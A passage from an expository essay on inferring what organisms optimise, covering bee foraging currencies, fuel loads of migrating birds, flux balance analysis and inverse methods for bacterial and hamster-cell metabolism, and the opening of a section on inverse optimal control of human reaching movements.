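*C* = 1.84 + 0.725*N* + 0.0050*N*²

The first term covers the costs that do not depend on the number of flowers, mainly the journey and the time in the hive. The last is the cost of carrying nectar between flowers. Every flower supplies the same 10 joules, so the most efficient trip is the one with the lowest cost per flower:

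*C*/*N* = 1.84/*N* + 0.725 + 0.0050*N*

As the number of visits increases, one term falls and the other rises, as with the width of Barlow's lenses. The best number is where the two terms are equal, at √(1.84/0.0050), or about 19 visits.

The rate model predicts about 55 visits, which is roughly a full crop. If the crop could hold more nectar, the predicted number would exceed 100. The two currencies give different predictions mostly because of the hive, where a bee spent nearly four minutes per trip but used only about 1 joule. A bee maximising its rate should collect a large load to offset this time, whereas a bee maximising efficiency has little reason to. A bee that goes home after 19 visits instead of 55 raises its efficiency by about 14% but lowers its rate by about 19%.

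The bees' loads were much closer to the efficiency model's predictions than to the rate model's. The researchers calculated a separate prediction for each bee from its own flight, feeding and hive times, then tested whether the average difference between prediction and observation was zero. They rejected the rate model (*t* = 8.54, *P* < 0.001) but could not reject the efficiency model (*t* = 0.43, *P* > 0.1).

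They also doubled and halved the metabolic rates in the models, since published measurements varied widely, and the efficiency model still fitted better. Leaving out the time in the hive brought the rate model closer to the data, because it removed the main reason for a large load, but the efficiency model still fitted significantly better (*P* = 0.01).

The experiment is stronger evidence against rate than for efficiency. It used twelve bees, and failing to reject efficiency with so few does not prove that bees maximise it. The test that efficiency passed also measured only the average error, in which errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The line that best fitted the observations had a slope of 0.66, where perfect predictions would give a slope of 1. On that line, a bee predicted to make 10 visits made about 15, and one predicted to make 35 made about 31.

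Kacelnik, Houston and Schmid-Hempel made this point themselves in a second paper, *Central-place foraging in honey bees* (1986), and tried the model on data that Josué Núñez had published in 1982. Núñez's bees flew between 100 and 2,000 metres to a feeder, and they filled their crops more when the nectar flowed faster or the journey was longer, as both currencies predict. To tell the currencies apart, the researchers calculated how much energy carrying nectar would have to use for each currency to fit best, then compared the answers with measurements of flying bees. Rate fitted only with a figure too high to match the measurements, whereas efficiency fitted with a plausible one. However, the efficiency model predicted full crops at every distance when nectar flowed fast, and at 600 metres or less the bees only partly filled theirs.

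### Why a bee might save energy

A bee that maximises its net rate brings home more energy each hour, so we need another reason why selection would favour efficiency. Schmid-Hempel and colleagues proposed that a worker can do only a limited amount of flying before its flight metabolism fails. If a worker can spend a fixed amount of energy in its lifetime, the net energy it delivers is that amount multiplied by its efficiency, whereas if it has a fixed number of hours to forage, the net energy it delivers is those hours multiplied by its net rate. In the 20-second example, a bee making 19 visits per trip spends about 20 milliwatts on average, compared with 28 for one that fills its crop, so it could forage for about 40% longer on the same energy budget.

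In 1982, Anna Neukirch found that a honeybee's lifespan depends on how much it flies, which supports the idea of a budget. But Kacelnik and colleagues acknowledged that they had thought of this explanation after seeing the results, so they wanted to test the model in other conditions.

Núñez explained the trends in his data differently. A bee that stays away from the hive for a long time misses information from other workers about better flowers, so it may do better to return early with a small load. The efficiency model is more exact because it predicts the size of the loads, but it depends on the assumption that carrying nectar takes a lot of energy.

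Moffatt (2000) challenged that assumption in *Changes in the metabolic rate of the foraging honeybee* by measuring the metabolic rate of free-flying bees at a feeder. Each time the flow of sugar doubled, the bees' metabolic rate rose by 18% and their final load by 25%. Bees with the same weight in the crop used more energy when the reward was higher, so the heavier load did not explain the rise in metabolic rate. At low flows, metabolic rate stayed constant during a visit even as the crop filled. Moffatt concluded that the reward affects how hard a bee works, and that small loads probably increase the exchange of information. This is a serious objection to the efficiency model, because if carrying nectar took no extra energy, the term 0.0050*N*² would disappear and efficiency would favour a full crop, just as rate does.

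Honeybees may also switch currencies. Stabentheiner and Kovac (2016), in *Honeybee economics*, measured the energy use and body temperature of 22 bees drinking sugar solution. When the bees could drink as fast as they liked, they used energy to keep warm, which let them drink faster. In cool weather, they even produced more body heat in the sun than in the shade. When the researchers limited the flow to 15 microlitres a minute, the bees relied more on the sun and warm air for heat, which saved energy. Stabentheiner and Kovac interpret this as a shift from maximising intake rate towards maximising efficiency.

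The bees' behaviour with a limited flow can be explained without a change of currency. If the feeder fixes how much sugar a bee gets and how long it takes, spending less energy increases both the net rate and the efficiency. The researchers also found no sign that leaving with a smaller load made a bee more efficient. But they calculated efficiency only for the stay at the feeder, where the bees did not fly between flowers, so this does not directly test the model for whole trips.

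### Bumblebees and slippery flowers

Pattrick, Symington and colleagues (2023), in *Bumblebees negotiate a trade-off between nectar quality and floral biomechanics*, designed an experiment in which efficiency and rate predicted different choices. They built slippery flowers that a bee could stand on when they were horizontal but almost always had to hover at when they were vertical. By comparing groups of bees that mostly chose one type or the other, they estimated that a slippery vertical flower raised the energy used per visit from 0.13 to 1.72 joules, but the duration only from 14.3 to 21.2 seconds. A full drop of their strongest sugar solution held about 140 joules, so the energy spent hovering barely changed a bee's net gain but greatly reduced its gain per joule spent.

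Each of 36 bees could choose among 15 vertical and 15 horizontal flowers. For two groups of 12 bees, the vertical flowers held a 50% sugar solution, while the horizontal ones held 35% for one group and 20% for the other. For the third group, all the flowers held 35%. The bees first learned the rewards on rough flowers that were easy to grip. On slippery flowers, the third group then almost completely avoided the vertical ones.

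In one of the other two groups, the horizontal flowers held a 35% solution, and most bees gave up the sweeter solution in the vertical flowers to feed there, which raised both their rate and their efficiency. In the other group, the horizontal flowers held a 20% solution, and 10 of the 12 bees kept hovering at the vertical flowers. They would have been more efficient at the horizontal ones, but the researchers found no significant difference in rate between the two options (*P* = 0.15). The combined results therefore fit maximising rate rather than efficiency.

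The rate model predicted only that the bees would lose nothing by continuing to hover, not that they would continue. To explain why they did, Pattrick and colleagues cite earlier evidence that bumblebees stay with familiar flowers when the alternatives are equally rewarding. They also urge caution because the result depends mainly on 12 bees in one experimental setting. An experiment would be more decisive if rate favoured the vertical flowers and efficiency favoured the horizontal ones.

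Charlton and Houston had also suggested testing the currencies by changing the energy content of the food but not the energy spent collecting it. In the honeybee equations, richer nectar of the same weight increases the best load for a bee maximising its rate, unless its crop is already full. The best load for a bee maximising efficiency doesn't change, because the same number of visits still minimises the energy spent per flower.

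The two species may have different currencies. A bumblebee colony has a short season in which to grow and reproduce, which could make a fast supply of sugar more valuable than long-lived workers. Honeybees live in larger colonies and usually forage only late in life. But the honeybee experiments measured how much a bee carried, while the bumblebee experiment measured which flowers a bee chose. Giving both species the same test would show whether the results differ because of the species or because of the decision tested.

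### Saving time or energy on migration

Most migrating birds alternate between flying and stopping to feed. Around 1990 Thomas Alerstam and Åke Lindström proposed that selection may have favoured birds that minimise the time, energy or danger of the whole journey. Each objective affects how much fuel, mainly fat, a bird should put on before leaving a stopover.

Fuel makes a bird heavier, so each additional gram takes it less far than the one before. Hedenström and Hedh (2024), in *Seasonal patterns and processes of migration in a long-distance migratory bird*, give the standard formula for flight range:

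*Y* = *c*(1 − 1/√(1 + *f*))

Here *Y* is the bird's flight range, *f* is its fuel load as a fraction of its lean mass, and *c* depends on the bird's shape and how efficiently it turns fuel into flight. Doubling the fuel load from half the lean mass to the full lean mass increases the range by only about 60%.

Suppose a bird puts on fuel at a rate *k* per day and loses *t*₀ days finding food at each new site. To minimise the time of the journey, it should maximise the distance it covers per day, *Y*/(*f*/*k* + *t*₀), if the time in the air is short enough to ignore. For modest loads, the solution is close to

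*f* ≈ 1.15√(*kt*₀)

Now suppose that the bird minimises the energy it uses per kilometre, and that settling at each new site costs it *f*₀ in fuel. It should minimise (*f* + *f*₀)/*Y*, which gives

*f* ≈ 1.15√*f*₀

This formula does not include the fuelling rate, so the bird should leave a rich site with the same load as a poor one, although it will take longer to reach that load at the poor site.

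The table compares these policies with the simplest alternative, a fixed length of stay. It assumes that the birds arrive without fuel and find similar food at every stop.

| Policy | Fuel load if fuelling is four times as fast | Length of stay |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay the same number of days | Four times as large | Unchanged |
| Minimise the time of the journey | About twice as large | About half |
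| Minimise energy per kilometre | Unchanged | A quarter |

A bird could also minimise the total energy it uses on migration, including what it burns on the ground. Gómez, Bayly and colleagues (2017), in *Fuel loads acquired at a stopover site influence the pace of intercontinental migration*, explain that such a bird, like a time-minimiser, should leave with more fuel where fuelling is faster. But its loads should be smaller than a time-minimiser's and should level off once it gains more than about 3% of its lean mass per day. A positive correlation between fuelling rate and departure load is therefore evidence against minimising energy per kilometre, but not against minimising total energy.

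### What the field tests found

Lindström and Alerstam (1992), in *Optimal fat loads in migrating birds*, tested the time-minimising model and found that the birds left with less fuel than it predicted. Klaassen and Lindström (1996), in *Departure fuel loads in time-minimizing migrating birds*, argued that the shortfall could arise because heavier birds use more energy. They kept the currency and changed a constraint. This is reasonable if heavier birds do use more energy, but the improved fit is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would have been.

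Later researchers mostly looked for the correlation. Schaub, Jenni and Bairlein (2008), in *Fuel stores, fuel accumulation, and the decision to depart from a migration stopover site*, found it in willow warblers on a German island, pied flycatchers in southern Spain and reed warblers in Morocco. But birds that always stayed ten days would show it too, because those that fuelled faster would have gained more by the time they left. This rule is a serious rival, since simulated birds that stayed ten days wherever they could gain fuel did almost as well as birds that followed the optimal policy. The lengths of stay at these three sites are evidence against the ten-day rule, because birds that gained fuel quickly left sooner than those that gained it at a medium rate. Birds that were losing fuel also left early.

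The evidence from grey-cheeked thrushes is harder to interpret. Gómez and colleagues studied these birds in northern Colombia before they crossed the Caribbean to North America. Departure loads rose steeply with fuelling rate and did not level off, the pattern the researchers expected if the birds were minimising time. The mean load was 44% of lean mass in 2015 and 60% in 2016, when the birds fuelled faster. But the average stay was almost identical in the two years, at 12.8 and 12.6 days, which would also be expected if the birds stayed for a fixed time. Radio tracking provided other evidence that the birds were saving time. Eleven thrushes appeared to have flown from Colombia to Jamaica or the North American mainland without stopping, and the birds with the largest loads reached North America up to 30 days faster than those with the smallest.

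*Optimal departure decisions of songbirds from an experimental stopover site* (2001) reports no significant correlation between departure load and fuelling rate in ten European robins given unlimited food. This suggests that the robins were minimising energy per kilometre, but with only ten birds a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one. The robins showed a much clearer preference for weather, leaving when there was a tailwind, high air pressure and no rain.

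Schmaljohann, Korner-Nievergelt and colleagues (2013), in *Stopover optimization in a long-distance migrant*, weighed northern wheatears in Alaska on electronic balances baited with mealworms. These small songbirds were about to cross the Bering Strait on a journey of nearly 15,000 kilometres to East Africa. In 21 birds, the correlation between departure load and fuelling rate was 0.26, compared with 0.61 in wheatears on the German island of Helgoland. The Alaskan correlation is closer to the prediction for minimising energy per kilometre than to the prediction for minimising time, but its 95% confidence interval (−0.22 to 0.65) is too wide to rule out minimising time. The Alaskan birds also left with three to five times as much fuel as they needed to fly through the longest night of the study, and carrying that much extra fuel wastes energy. The researchers suggest that the birds were insuring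 themselves against poor feeding conditions farther on, which neither model includes.

A sea crossing can also change what a time-minimiser should do. *Obligatory barrier crossing and adaptive fuel management in migratory birds* adapts the model to wheatears that must cross the Atlantic. Every bird needs a minimum fuel load to get across, so load should increase with fuelling rate only above that minimum. A biologist who studied only slow-fuelling birds at such a site could mistake time-minimisers for energy-minimisers. This does not explain the Alaskan result, because those wheatears already had enough fuel to cross the strait when they arrived.

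Another possible test is to count the flights. According to *Consequences of migratory distance, habitat distribution and season on the migratory process*, a shorebird minimising energy should divide a journey of about 2,000 kilometres into three or four flights if settling at a new site takes little energy, whereas a bird minimising time should usually make only one or two. But if settling takes a lot of energy, an energy-minimiser should also make one or two, so the test requires a good estimate of the energy used in settling, which is difficult to measure.

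Hedenström and Hedh fitted little ringed plovers with data loggers instead of weighing them at every stop. These small shorebirds breed in southern Sweden and mostly winter in sub-Saharan Africa. The 20 loggers that worked recorded when the birds were flying throughout their migrations. A plover that minimised only energy should have left every stop with the same amount of fuel, so its flights should have been about equally long however long it had stopped. But longer stops preceded longer flights, so the researchers rejected pure energy minimisation.

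Hedenström and Hedh also tested a prediction about the order of the flights. A bird minimising time should take on little fuel if it expects better feeding ahead, and a lot if it expects worse. If food improves along the route in autumn and declines in spring, flights should get longer over the autumn journey and shorter over the spring one, as the plovers' flights did. Hedenström and Hedh concluded that the birds minimise time in both seasons, but they assumed the changes in food supply and did not measure them. Most of the plovers also paused for weeks in autumn, probably to begin moulting, so they were not simply travelling as fast as they could.

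The plover results are strong evidence against a fixed departure load, but they do not show whether the birds minimise time or total energy use, because under either policy the load would vary with the fuelling rate. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know the plovers' fuel loads and fuelling rates, which the loggers did not record.

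## Inferring the objectives of cell metabolism

Biologists know a bacterium's options in much more detail than a migrating bird's. A cell's metabolism is the network of chemical reactions that turns food into energy and building materials. For *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium that grows easily in the laboratory, biologists know most of these reactions and the proportions in which each one consumes and produces chemicals. They know much less about why the cell runs some reactions faster than others. The rate of a reaction is called its flux. A cell can divide the same food among its reactions in an enormous number of ways.

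Flux balance analysis predicts the fluxes by maximising an objective under constraints. Lin, Khattar and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Metabolic Objectives and Trade-Offs*, give the standard form:

maximise *c*·*v*, subject to *Sv* = 0 and *v*ₘᵢₙ ≤ *v* ≤ *v*ₘₐₓ

Here *v* is the list of fluxes. The matrix *S* has a row for each chemical and a column for each reaction, and each entry is the number of molecules of the chemical that the reaction produces (positive) or consumes (negative). The condition *Sv* = 0 means that the cell makes each internal chemical exactly as fast as it uses it. The bounds on *v* represent constraints, such as a limited supply of a nutrient or a reaction that can run in only one direction.

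The objective is *c*, a list of weights, and *c*·*v* is the sum of each flux multiplied by its weight. In most studies, the only weight above zero belongs to the biomass reaction, whose flux represents growth. This artificial reaction consumes amino acids, fats and other materials in the proportions found in real cells.

The method doesn't need data on how fast each enzyme works, which biologists seldom have. In *What do cells actually want?*, Feist and Palsson (2016) point out that the constraints in such a model represent physical and chemical causes, while the objective represents evolutionary causes, the changes over many generations that made the organism fitter.

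### A network small enough to solve by hand

Suppose that a cell can take up at most 10 units of glucose an hour. It can burn a unit of glucose to make 20 units of ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell, or turn it into a unit of building material. Growing by one unit takes one unit of building material and 5 units of ATP. The cell spends any other ATP on work such as pumping salts across its membrane. The balance equations are:

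glucose: uptake = burned + built

building material: built = growth

ATP: 20 × burned = 5 × growth + other work

Combining these with the limit on uptake gives

25 × growth + other work ≤ 200

A cell that maximises growth turns 8 units of glucose into building material and burns 2. It grows by 8 units an hour and has no ATP left for other work. A cell that maximises ATP for other work burns all 10 units of glucose, makes 200 units of ATP and does not grow.

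Maximising ATP alone implies no growth, a poor prediction for a bacterium in a rich broth, so biologists who test this objective usually fix growth at the rate they measured. If growth is fixed at 4, the cell builds with 4 units of glucose, burns 6 and has 100 units of ATP left for other work. It therefore burns 60% of its glucose, compared with 20% if it maximised growth.

If the cell maximises growth, doubling its glucose supply doubles every flux, and the cell still burns 20% of its glucose. In this case the model therefore maximises growth per unit of glucose, although biologists often describe it as maximising the growth rate. In the terms used for honeybees, this objective is closer to efficiency than to rate.

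### Eleven objectives for *E. coli*

To find out which routes a real cell uses, biologists feed it glucose that contains carbon-13, a heavier form of carbon, and work out the fluxes from where the heavy atoms end up. *Systematic evaluation of objective functions for predicting intracellular fluxes in Escherichia coli* (Schuetz, Kuepfer and Sauer, 2007) compared fluxes measured this way with the predictions of 11 objectives, in a network of 98 reactions and 60 chemicals. The objectives included maximising growth, maximising ATP, minimising the total flux and using as few reactions as possible. Another was maximising ATP per unit of flux, the ATP produced divided by the sum of the squares of all the fluxes. The divisor is a rough measure of how much enzyme the cell needs.

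The researchers tested every objective alone, with each of seven optional constraints, such as a cap on oxygen uptake, and with all seven at once. They compared the resulting 99 combinations with data from six conditions. Three were batch cultures with plenty of glucose and either oxygen, nitrate (which *E. coli* can use in place of oxygen) or neither. The other three were continuous cultures, known as chemostats, in which a shortage of one nutrient limited growth. Glucose was scarce in two, one growing slowly and one quickly, and ammonium was scarce in the third.

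Since the balance equations tie the fluxes together, ten of them were enough to describe the whole network. Schuetz and colleagues expressed each as a share at a branch point, like the share of glucose burned in the example above. They then measured the distance between prediction and data as

distance = Σ *W*ᵢ(predicted shareᵢ − measured shareᵢ)²

where the weight *W*ᵢ is larger for shares that the experiments had measured more precisely. An error of 0.1 therefore counts for more in a share known to within 0.02 than in one known to within 0.1.

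A harder problem was that an objective often has many optimal solutions, which achieve the same maximum with different fluxes. Maximising growth without extra constraints left four of the ten shares undetermined, whereas maximising ATP determined all ten. Many earlier studies had picked one optimal solution arbitrarily, which could make an objective look better or worse than it was. Schuetz and colleagues instead held the objective at its maximum and searched for the solutions closest to and farthest from the data. They reported the whole range, so an objective could not do well merely because one of its solutions happened to fit.

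The objectives that divide by flux do not produce ties, but the search for the optimum can stop at a local peak instead of the highest one. The researchers ran these optimisations from 100 random starting points and then checked that small changes to the result did not improve it.

No single objective gave the best predictions in all six conditions. When glucose was plentiful and the bacteria had oxygen or nitrate, ATP per unit of flux fitted best without extra constraints. When a nutrient was scarce, total ATP and growth, both per unit of glucose, fitted best. In the batch culture with neither oxygen nor nitrate, all the main objectives fitted about equally well, because the cell had few options and some measurements were uncertain.

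The largest difference between plentiful and scarce glucose was in the secretion of acetate, a waste product that still contains usable energy. When glucose was plentiful and oxygen was present, the bacteria turned 58% of their acetyl-coenzyme A, a chemical where major metabolic pathways meet, into acetate and secreted it. When glucose was scarce, they secreted none. ATP per unit of flux was the only objective that predicted the secretion and also fitted the other fluxes well without an added constraint.

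A second small example shows how it does so. Suppose that a short route of two reactions turns a unit of glucose into acetate and 4 units of ATP, and a long route of ten reactions burns it completely for 10 units. If a share *x* of the glucose takes the long route, the objective is

(4 + 6*x*) / [2(1 − *x*)² + 10*x*²]

A cell that maximises total ATP sends all its glucose down the long route, so *x* is 1 and the ratio above is also 1. The ratio peaks at about 3.1 when *x* is about 0.25, so a cell that maximises ATP per unit of flux sends about three-quarters of its glucose down the short route and secretes acetate.

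Schuetz and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between yield and speed. A cell with little food does better to get as much as possible from each molecule. When food is plentiful, short routes save enzymes and let the cell make ATP faster, which may outweigh the wasted energy. They could not tell which of these advantages had mattered in evolution.

The constraints make this interpretation less certain. Maximising total ATP predicted acetate secretion nearly as well if the model also capped oxygen uptake at or below about 15 millimoles per gram of cells per hour, roughly the highest rate measured in experiments. The cell might therefore secrete acetate because it maximises ATP but can't take up oxygen fast enough to burn all its glucose. Maximising growth could also reproduce the data, but in the standard version of the model it needed an unrealistically low cap of 5 to 7 millimoles.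 Maximising ATP per unit of flux predicted the chemostat data very poorly without the added constraints, but fitted both glucose-limited cultures well with all of them in place.

The comparison also gave the ATP objectives an advantage. The researchers fixed the growth rate at its measured value for every objective except the two based on growth, for which the growth rate had to be predicted.

### A ranking by probability

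In *Bayesian-based selection of metabolic objective functions*, Knorr, Jain and Srivastava (2007) gave each candidate objective a probability instead of a distance. In Bayesian statistics, the probability of a hypothesis after seeing the data is proportional to its probability beforehand multiplied by how likely the data would be if the hypothesis were true. Here the data were more likely under an objective whose predicted fluxes were closer to the measured ones.

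According to Lin and colleagues, the five candidate objectives were maximising growth, maximising ATP production, minimising ATP production, minimising nutrient uptake and minimising the production of redox potential. The last means producing as few as possible of the molecules, such as NADH, that carry electrons from food. This objective ranked as the most probable for *E. coli* growing on succinate, which the bacterium can use instead of glucose.

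Schuetz and colleagues included the same objective among their 11, and it predicted the internal fluxes of bacteria growing on glucose much worse than the leading candidates. They saw no contradiction, because an objective can predict how fast a cell grows and what it takes in and secretes without predicting its internal fluxes. The two studies also fed the cells different foods. Knorr and colleagues tested each candidate separately, so their method could not have selected a combination of two.

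### Working backwards to the weights

In *Toward unbiased objective functions in constraint-based modeling*, Dong, Nielsen and Li (2026) argue that the choice of objective has traditionally been subjective. An alternative is to treat the weights in *c* as unknown and infer them from the fluxes.

Suppose that the objective for the first small network can give weight only to growth and to ATP for other work. One unit of growth uses as much glucose as 25 units of ATP. If the objective gives a unit of growth more than 25 times the weight of a unit of ATP, the best cell only grows, and if it gives less, the best cell only makes ATP. A biologist who observes a cell growing at 8 units an hour can infer that the ratio of the weights is at least 25, but cannot tell whether it is 30 or 3,000.

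A cell that grows at 4 and uses 100 units of ATP for other work is optimal only if the ratio of the weight on growth to the weight on ATP is exactly 25. At that ratio, every division of the glucose between growth and ATP is equally good, so putting the inferred weights back into the model would not predict the cell's fluxes. The ratio also does not mean that growth matters 25 times as much to the cell, because it comes entirely from the chemistry.

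*Optimization-based framework for inferring and testing hypothesized metabolic objective functions* (Burgard and Maranas, 2003) introduced ObjFind, one of the earliest methods for inferring a cell's objective from measured fluxes. ObjFind assigns weights, called coefficients of importance, to reactions already in the network. It searches for the weights that bring the fluxes maximising the weighted sum as close as possible to the measured ones. A high weight means that the data are consistent with the cell maximising the flux through that reaction.

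Burgard and Maranas applied ObjFind to *E. coli* grown with and without oxygen. The biomass reaction's weight was 9 times the next largest with oxygen and 15 times without it. The weights were similar in the two conditions although the fluxes were very different, as one would expect if the cell had the same objective in both. This is better evidence than a fit to one condition. But almost any objective was later found to fit *E. coli* in a batch culture without oxygen or nitrate, so data from such conditions may not be a demanding test.

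ObjFind cannot identify an objective that is missing from the network. *Predicting biological system objectives de novo from internal state measurements* (Gianchandani, Oberhardt and colleagues, 2008) tries to solve this problem with a method called BOSS. It adds a reaction to the network, as a new column in *S*, with unknown quantities of each chemical. BOSS then looks for the quantities that bring the predicted fluxes closest to the measured ones when the cell maximises the new reaction. Because the problem has many local optima, the researchers ran BOSS repeatedly from random starting points, discarded the poor fits and grouped the rest by similarity. They took the average of the largest group as the objective.

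Gianchandani and colleagues tested BOSS on yeast, using a network of 62 reactions with a complete set of fluxes from a carbon-13 experiment. When they deleted the biomass reaction, BOSS reconstructed the reaction's proportions almost perfectly. They regard this as confirmation that yeast metabolism maximises growth.

The balance equations suggest a simpler explanation. Suppose we delete the growth reaction from the first small network and observe a cell that takes up 10 units of glucose, burns 2, builds with 8 and does no other work. Every hour it makes 8 units of building material and 40 of ATP, all of which the missing reaction must consume. That reaction must therefore use 5 units of ATP for each unit of building material, which is the ratio in the growth reaction. This subtraction does not assume that the cell maximises anything. With every other flux in the yeast network supplied to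 BOSS, the same subtraction would recover the biomass reaction.

The researchers also tried leaving the biomass reaction in the network. BOSS then returned no new objective, so they withheld the measured flux of each reaction in turn and checked how closely the objective it returned resembled that reaction. The closest match was again biomass, followed by the reaction representing ATP used to maintain the cell. The method tolerated errors of up to about 15% in the fluxes. BOSS could help discover an unknown product that a cell is making, but a match to the biomass reaction is weak evidence that the cell maximises growth.

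### How invFBA finds a whole set of objectives

ObjFind and BOSS are prone to local optima because they solve for the predicted fluxes and the objective at the same time, and their equations multiply one unknown by another. *Mapping the landscape of metabolic goals of a cell* (Zhao, Stettner and colleagues, 2016) avoids this with inverse flux balance analysis (invFBA), which treats the measured fluxes as fixed.

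When a set of fluxes is optimal, every chemical can be assigned a value such that no reaction could produce a net gain in value by changing its flux, except those already at a limit. In the first small network, if a unit of growth is worth 25 and a unit of ATP is worth 1, a unit of glucose and a unit of building material are each worth 20. Burning glucose, making building material from it and growing all produce as much value as they use up. Only uptake produces a net gain, and it is already at its maximum rate. Because the fluxes are known numbers, the unknown weights and values appear only in linear equations, and a computer can reliably find the best solution even in a network with thousands of reactions.

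Measured fluxes contain errors and are rarely exactly optimal for any objective, so the program finds the weights under which they fall least short of the optimum. It then selects the solution whose weights have the smallest total size, which tends to make most of them zero. A companion method calculates how far each weight can vary while the fluxes remain optimal.

Zhao and colleagues first tested invFBA on simulated *E. coli*, using fluxes they had generated by maximising growth. The method recovered growth as an objective on glucose, succinate and glycerol, but other objectives fitted too. On succinate, one was maximising succinate uptake, since a cell that grows as fast as possible must also take up its limiting nutrient as fast as possible.

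The researchers added errors to the simulated fluxes, and the growth objective became hard to detect once the errors reached somewhere between 1 and 10% of the fluxes' overall size.

They then analysed fluxes measured in *E. coli* that had evolved in the laboratory for 50,000 generations, and in its ancestor. Infinitely many objectives were compatible with each strain's fluxes, but maximising growth alone was not compatible with any strain's. This result depends on the accuracy of the measurements, because in the simulations a modest error was enough to hide a growth objective. But the compatible objectives differed between strains that secreted little acetate and those that secreted a lot, so the method detected a real difference in the data even though it could not identify a single objective for either group.

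Zhao and colleagues warn that a unique answer may be impossible even after adding rules that favour simple objectives. They attribute this to the mathematics of linear metabolic models, not to a weakness of their algorithm. They also caution against reading the weights as measures of importance, because the size of a weight partly reflects the units. Typical values are about 1 per hour for growth flux and about 20 millimoles per gram per hour for glucose uptake.

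A large weight may also be unrelated to any benefit to the cell. In another bacterium, *Shewanella oneidensis*, the highest possible weight on secreting pyruvate rose and fell with the amount the cells secreted. Zhao and colleagues point out that the cells may have lost pyruvate because they took in food faster than they could process it.

The main practical obstacle is that invFBA needs a flux for every reaction in the network. Carbon-13 experiments usually measure only a few of these fluxes, in central metabolism, so biologists can apply the method to experimental data only in small networks.

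### Why growth is a doubtful objective for mammalian cells

A bacterium that divides faster than its neighbours leaves more descendants, if nothing else differs. But a liver cell's descendants die with the animal, and its genes reach the next generation only through copies in eggs or sperm. Selection therefore favours liver cells that help the whole animal to reproduce, and a liver cell that grew as fast as it could would resemble a cancer cell.

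Most cells in an adult mammal seldom divide, but many are very active. Lin and colleagues note that the brain, muscles and liver consume half the body's oxygen, which supports work such as contracting muscles and maintaining the electrical charge of nerve cells. Because nerve cells hardly grow, maximising growth is a poor objective for modelling their metabolism. Even early embryos may keep their nutrient consumption low to avoid damage.

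The objective is harder to infer for mammalian cells than for bacteria because biologists have fewer flux measurements for them and their networks are larger. *Inferring the Metabolic Objectives of Mammalian Cells via Inverse Modeling* introduces a version of ObjFind that uses measurements of chemicals in the cell as well as fluxes. In *CellTarget*, Monteiro, Morrissey and Kontoravdi (2026) designed a method that works with an incomplete set of fluxes and checks that the inferred objective predicts those fluxes when put back into the model.

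### CellTarget and the hamster cells

Monteiro and colleagues applied CellTarget to Chinese hamster ovary cells, which drug companies grow in large tanks to make antibodies. These cells do divide, but models that maximise growth tend to predict faster growth than researchers measure. The team used published data from two cell lines, one that produces an antibody and one that does not, each during rapid growth and after growth had levelled off.

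CellTarget works on two levels. The lower level is a flux balance model that uses curved functions of the weighted fluxes instead of the usual sum *c*·*v*. The upper level compares the predicted fluxes with the measured ones, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The computer repeats these steps until the error stops falling. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. For the hamster cells, the researchers ran the procedure from five starting points and kept the solution with the smallest error.

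A preliminary test used simulated fluxes in a network of five reactions, so the researchers knew the true objective was to keep the fluxes as small as possible overall. They inferred the weights three times, each time with a different curved function. All three versions reproduced the fluxes closely, but their weights differed.

For the hamster cells, they varied the list of reactions that could be given a weight. The shortest list contained growth, antibody production and the exchange of lactate, glucose, asparagine and glutamine with the surroundings. The next contained every measured flux into or out of the cell, and the third added the measured fluxes inside it. The longest contained every reaction in the model. They also compared a network of 144 reactions with a genome-scale one, which is meant to include all the metabolic reactions that the animal's genes make possible.

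The predicted fluxes matched the measured ones well in every case, and neither a longer list nor a larger network improved the match. The inferred objective did change. For the antibody-producing cells during rapid growth, the largest weights were on these reactions:

| Reactions that could carry a weight | Network of 144 reactions | Genome-scale network |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest list | Growth, antibody production, glutamine uptake | Glutamine uptake |
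| All measured exchanges with the surroundings | Exchange of threonine, alanine, phenylalanine and asparagine, about equally | Glutamine uptake, growth, exchange of tyrosine and lysine |

A biologist who used only the small network and the shortest list would reach a plausible conclusion, that cells engineered to make an antibody prioritise growth and antibody production. With the genome-scale network, the same data would suggest that the cells' main objective was to take up glutamine, an amino acid they use as food. As with succinate in *E. coli*, taking up food is more likely to be a means to growth than an objective in itself.

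The genome-scale network usually concentrated the weight on one or two reactions. Monteiro and colleagues suggest that it may better identify the main drivers of metabolism, although they conclude that a larger network does not guarantee this. A more concentrated answer is easier to interpret, but both networks predicted the fluxes equally well, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer it.

With the shortest list and the small network, more weight went to glucose uptake and lactate secretion after growth levelled off, as one might expect if the cells were then using more of their food to maintain themselves. With longer lists, the weight spread over many reactions. Monteiro and colleagues think this most likely means that the data could not determine the objective, although they also suggest that cells may pursue several objectives at once.

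They conclude that the constraints mattered more than the objective in determining the fluxes. One reason is that they used the experimental measurements twice, taking the middle value of each measured flux as the target for the upper level and the range of the measurements as bounds on the fluxes in the lower level. A model that has to keep its fluxes within the measured ranges will predict them fairly well under almost any objective. The bounds may not explain all of the agreement, since an adapted version of ObjFind predicted the antibody-producing cells' fluxes poorly.

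The first small network shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose measured growth is between 3.9 and 4.1 units an hour and the model uses these figures as bounds. Maximising growth then predicts 4.1 and maximising ATP for other work predicts 3.9, so both are within 3% of the middle value. Without the bounds, the predictions were 8 and 0. In this example, tighter bounds on growth would only bring the two predictions closer together, although Monteiro and colleagues expect more precise measurements to reduce the number of objectives that fit. Measuring the ATP spent on other work would distinguish the two objectives, as long as the model did not also use that measurement as a bound.

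## Recovering cost functions from movement

A person reaching for a cup could move their hand along countless paths, but people reach in much the same way. The hand travels nearly straight, and its speed rises and falls in a bell-shaped curve. Since the 1980s, researchers have explained these patterns by supposing that people minimise a cost, such as the energy they use or the jerkiness of the motion. Inverse optimal control recovers such a cost function from recorded movements or other behaviour over time.

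### Searching for the weights

Researchers begin with a list of basis costs, each a quantity that people might be minimising, and assume that the total cost of a movement is a weighted sum:

total cost = *w*₁*C*₁ + *w*₂*C*₂ + …

Here *C*₁ might be the energy used and *C*₂ the jerkiness, and the weights *w* are unknown. The usual procedure is a search on two levels, as in CellTarget:

1. Choose the basis costs and build a model of the body.
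2. Guess the weights.
3. Compute the movement that minimises the weighted sum.
4. Measure how far this movement is from the recorded one.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the distance, and return to step 3 until it stops falling.

The computer has to solve a complete forward problem for every guess.

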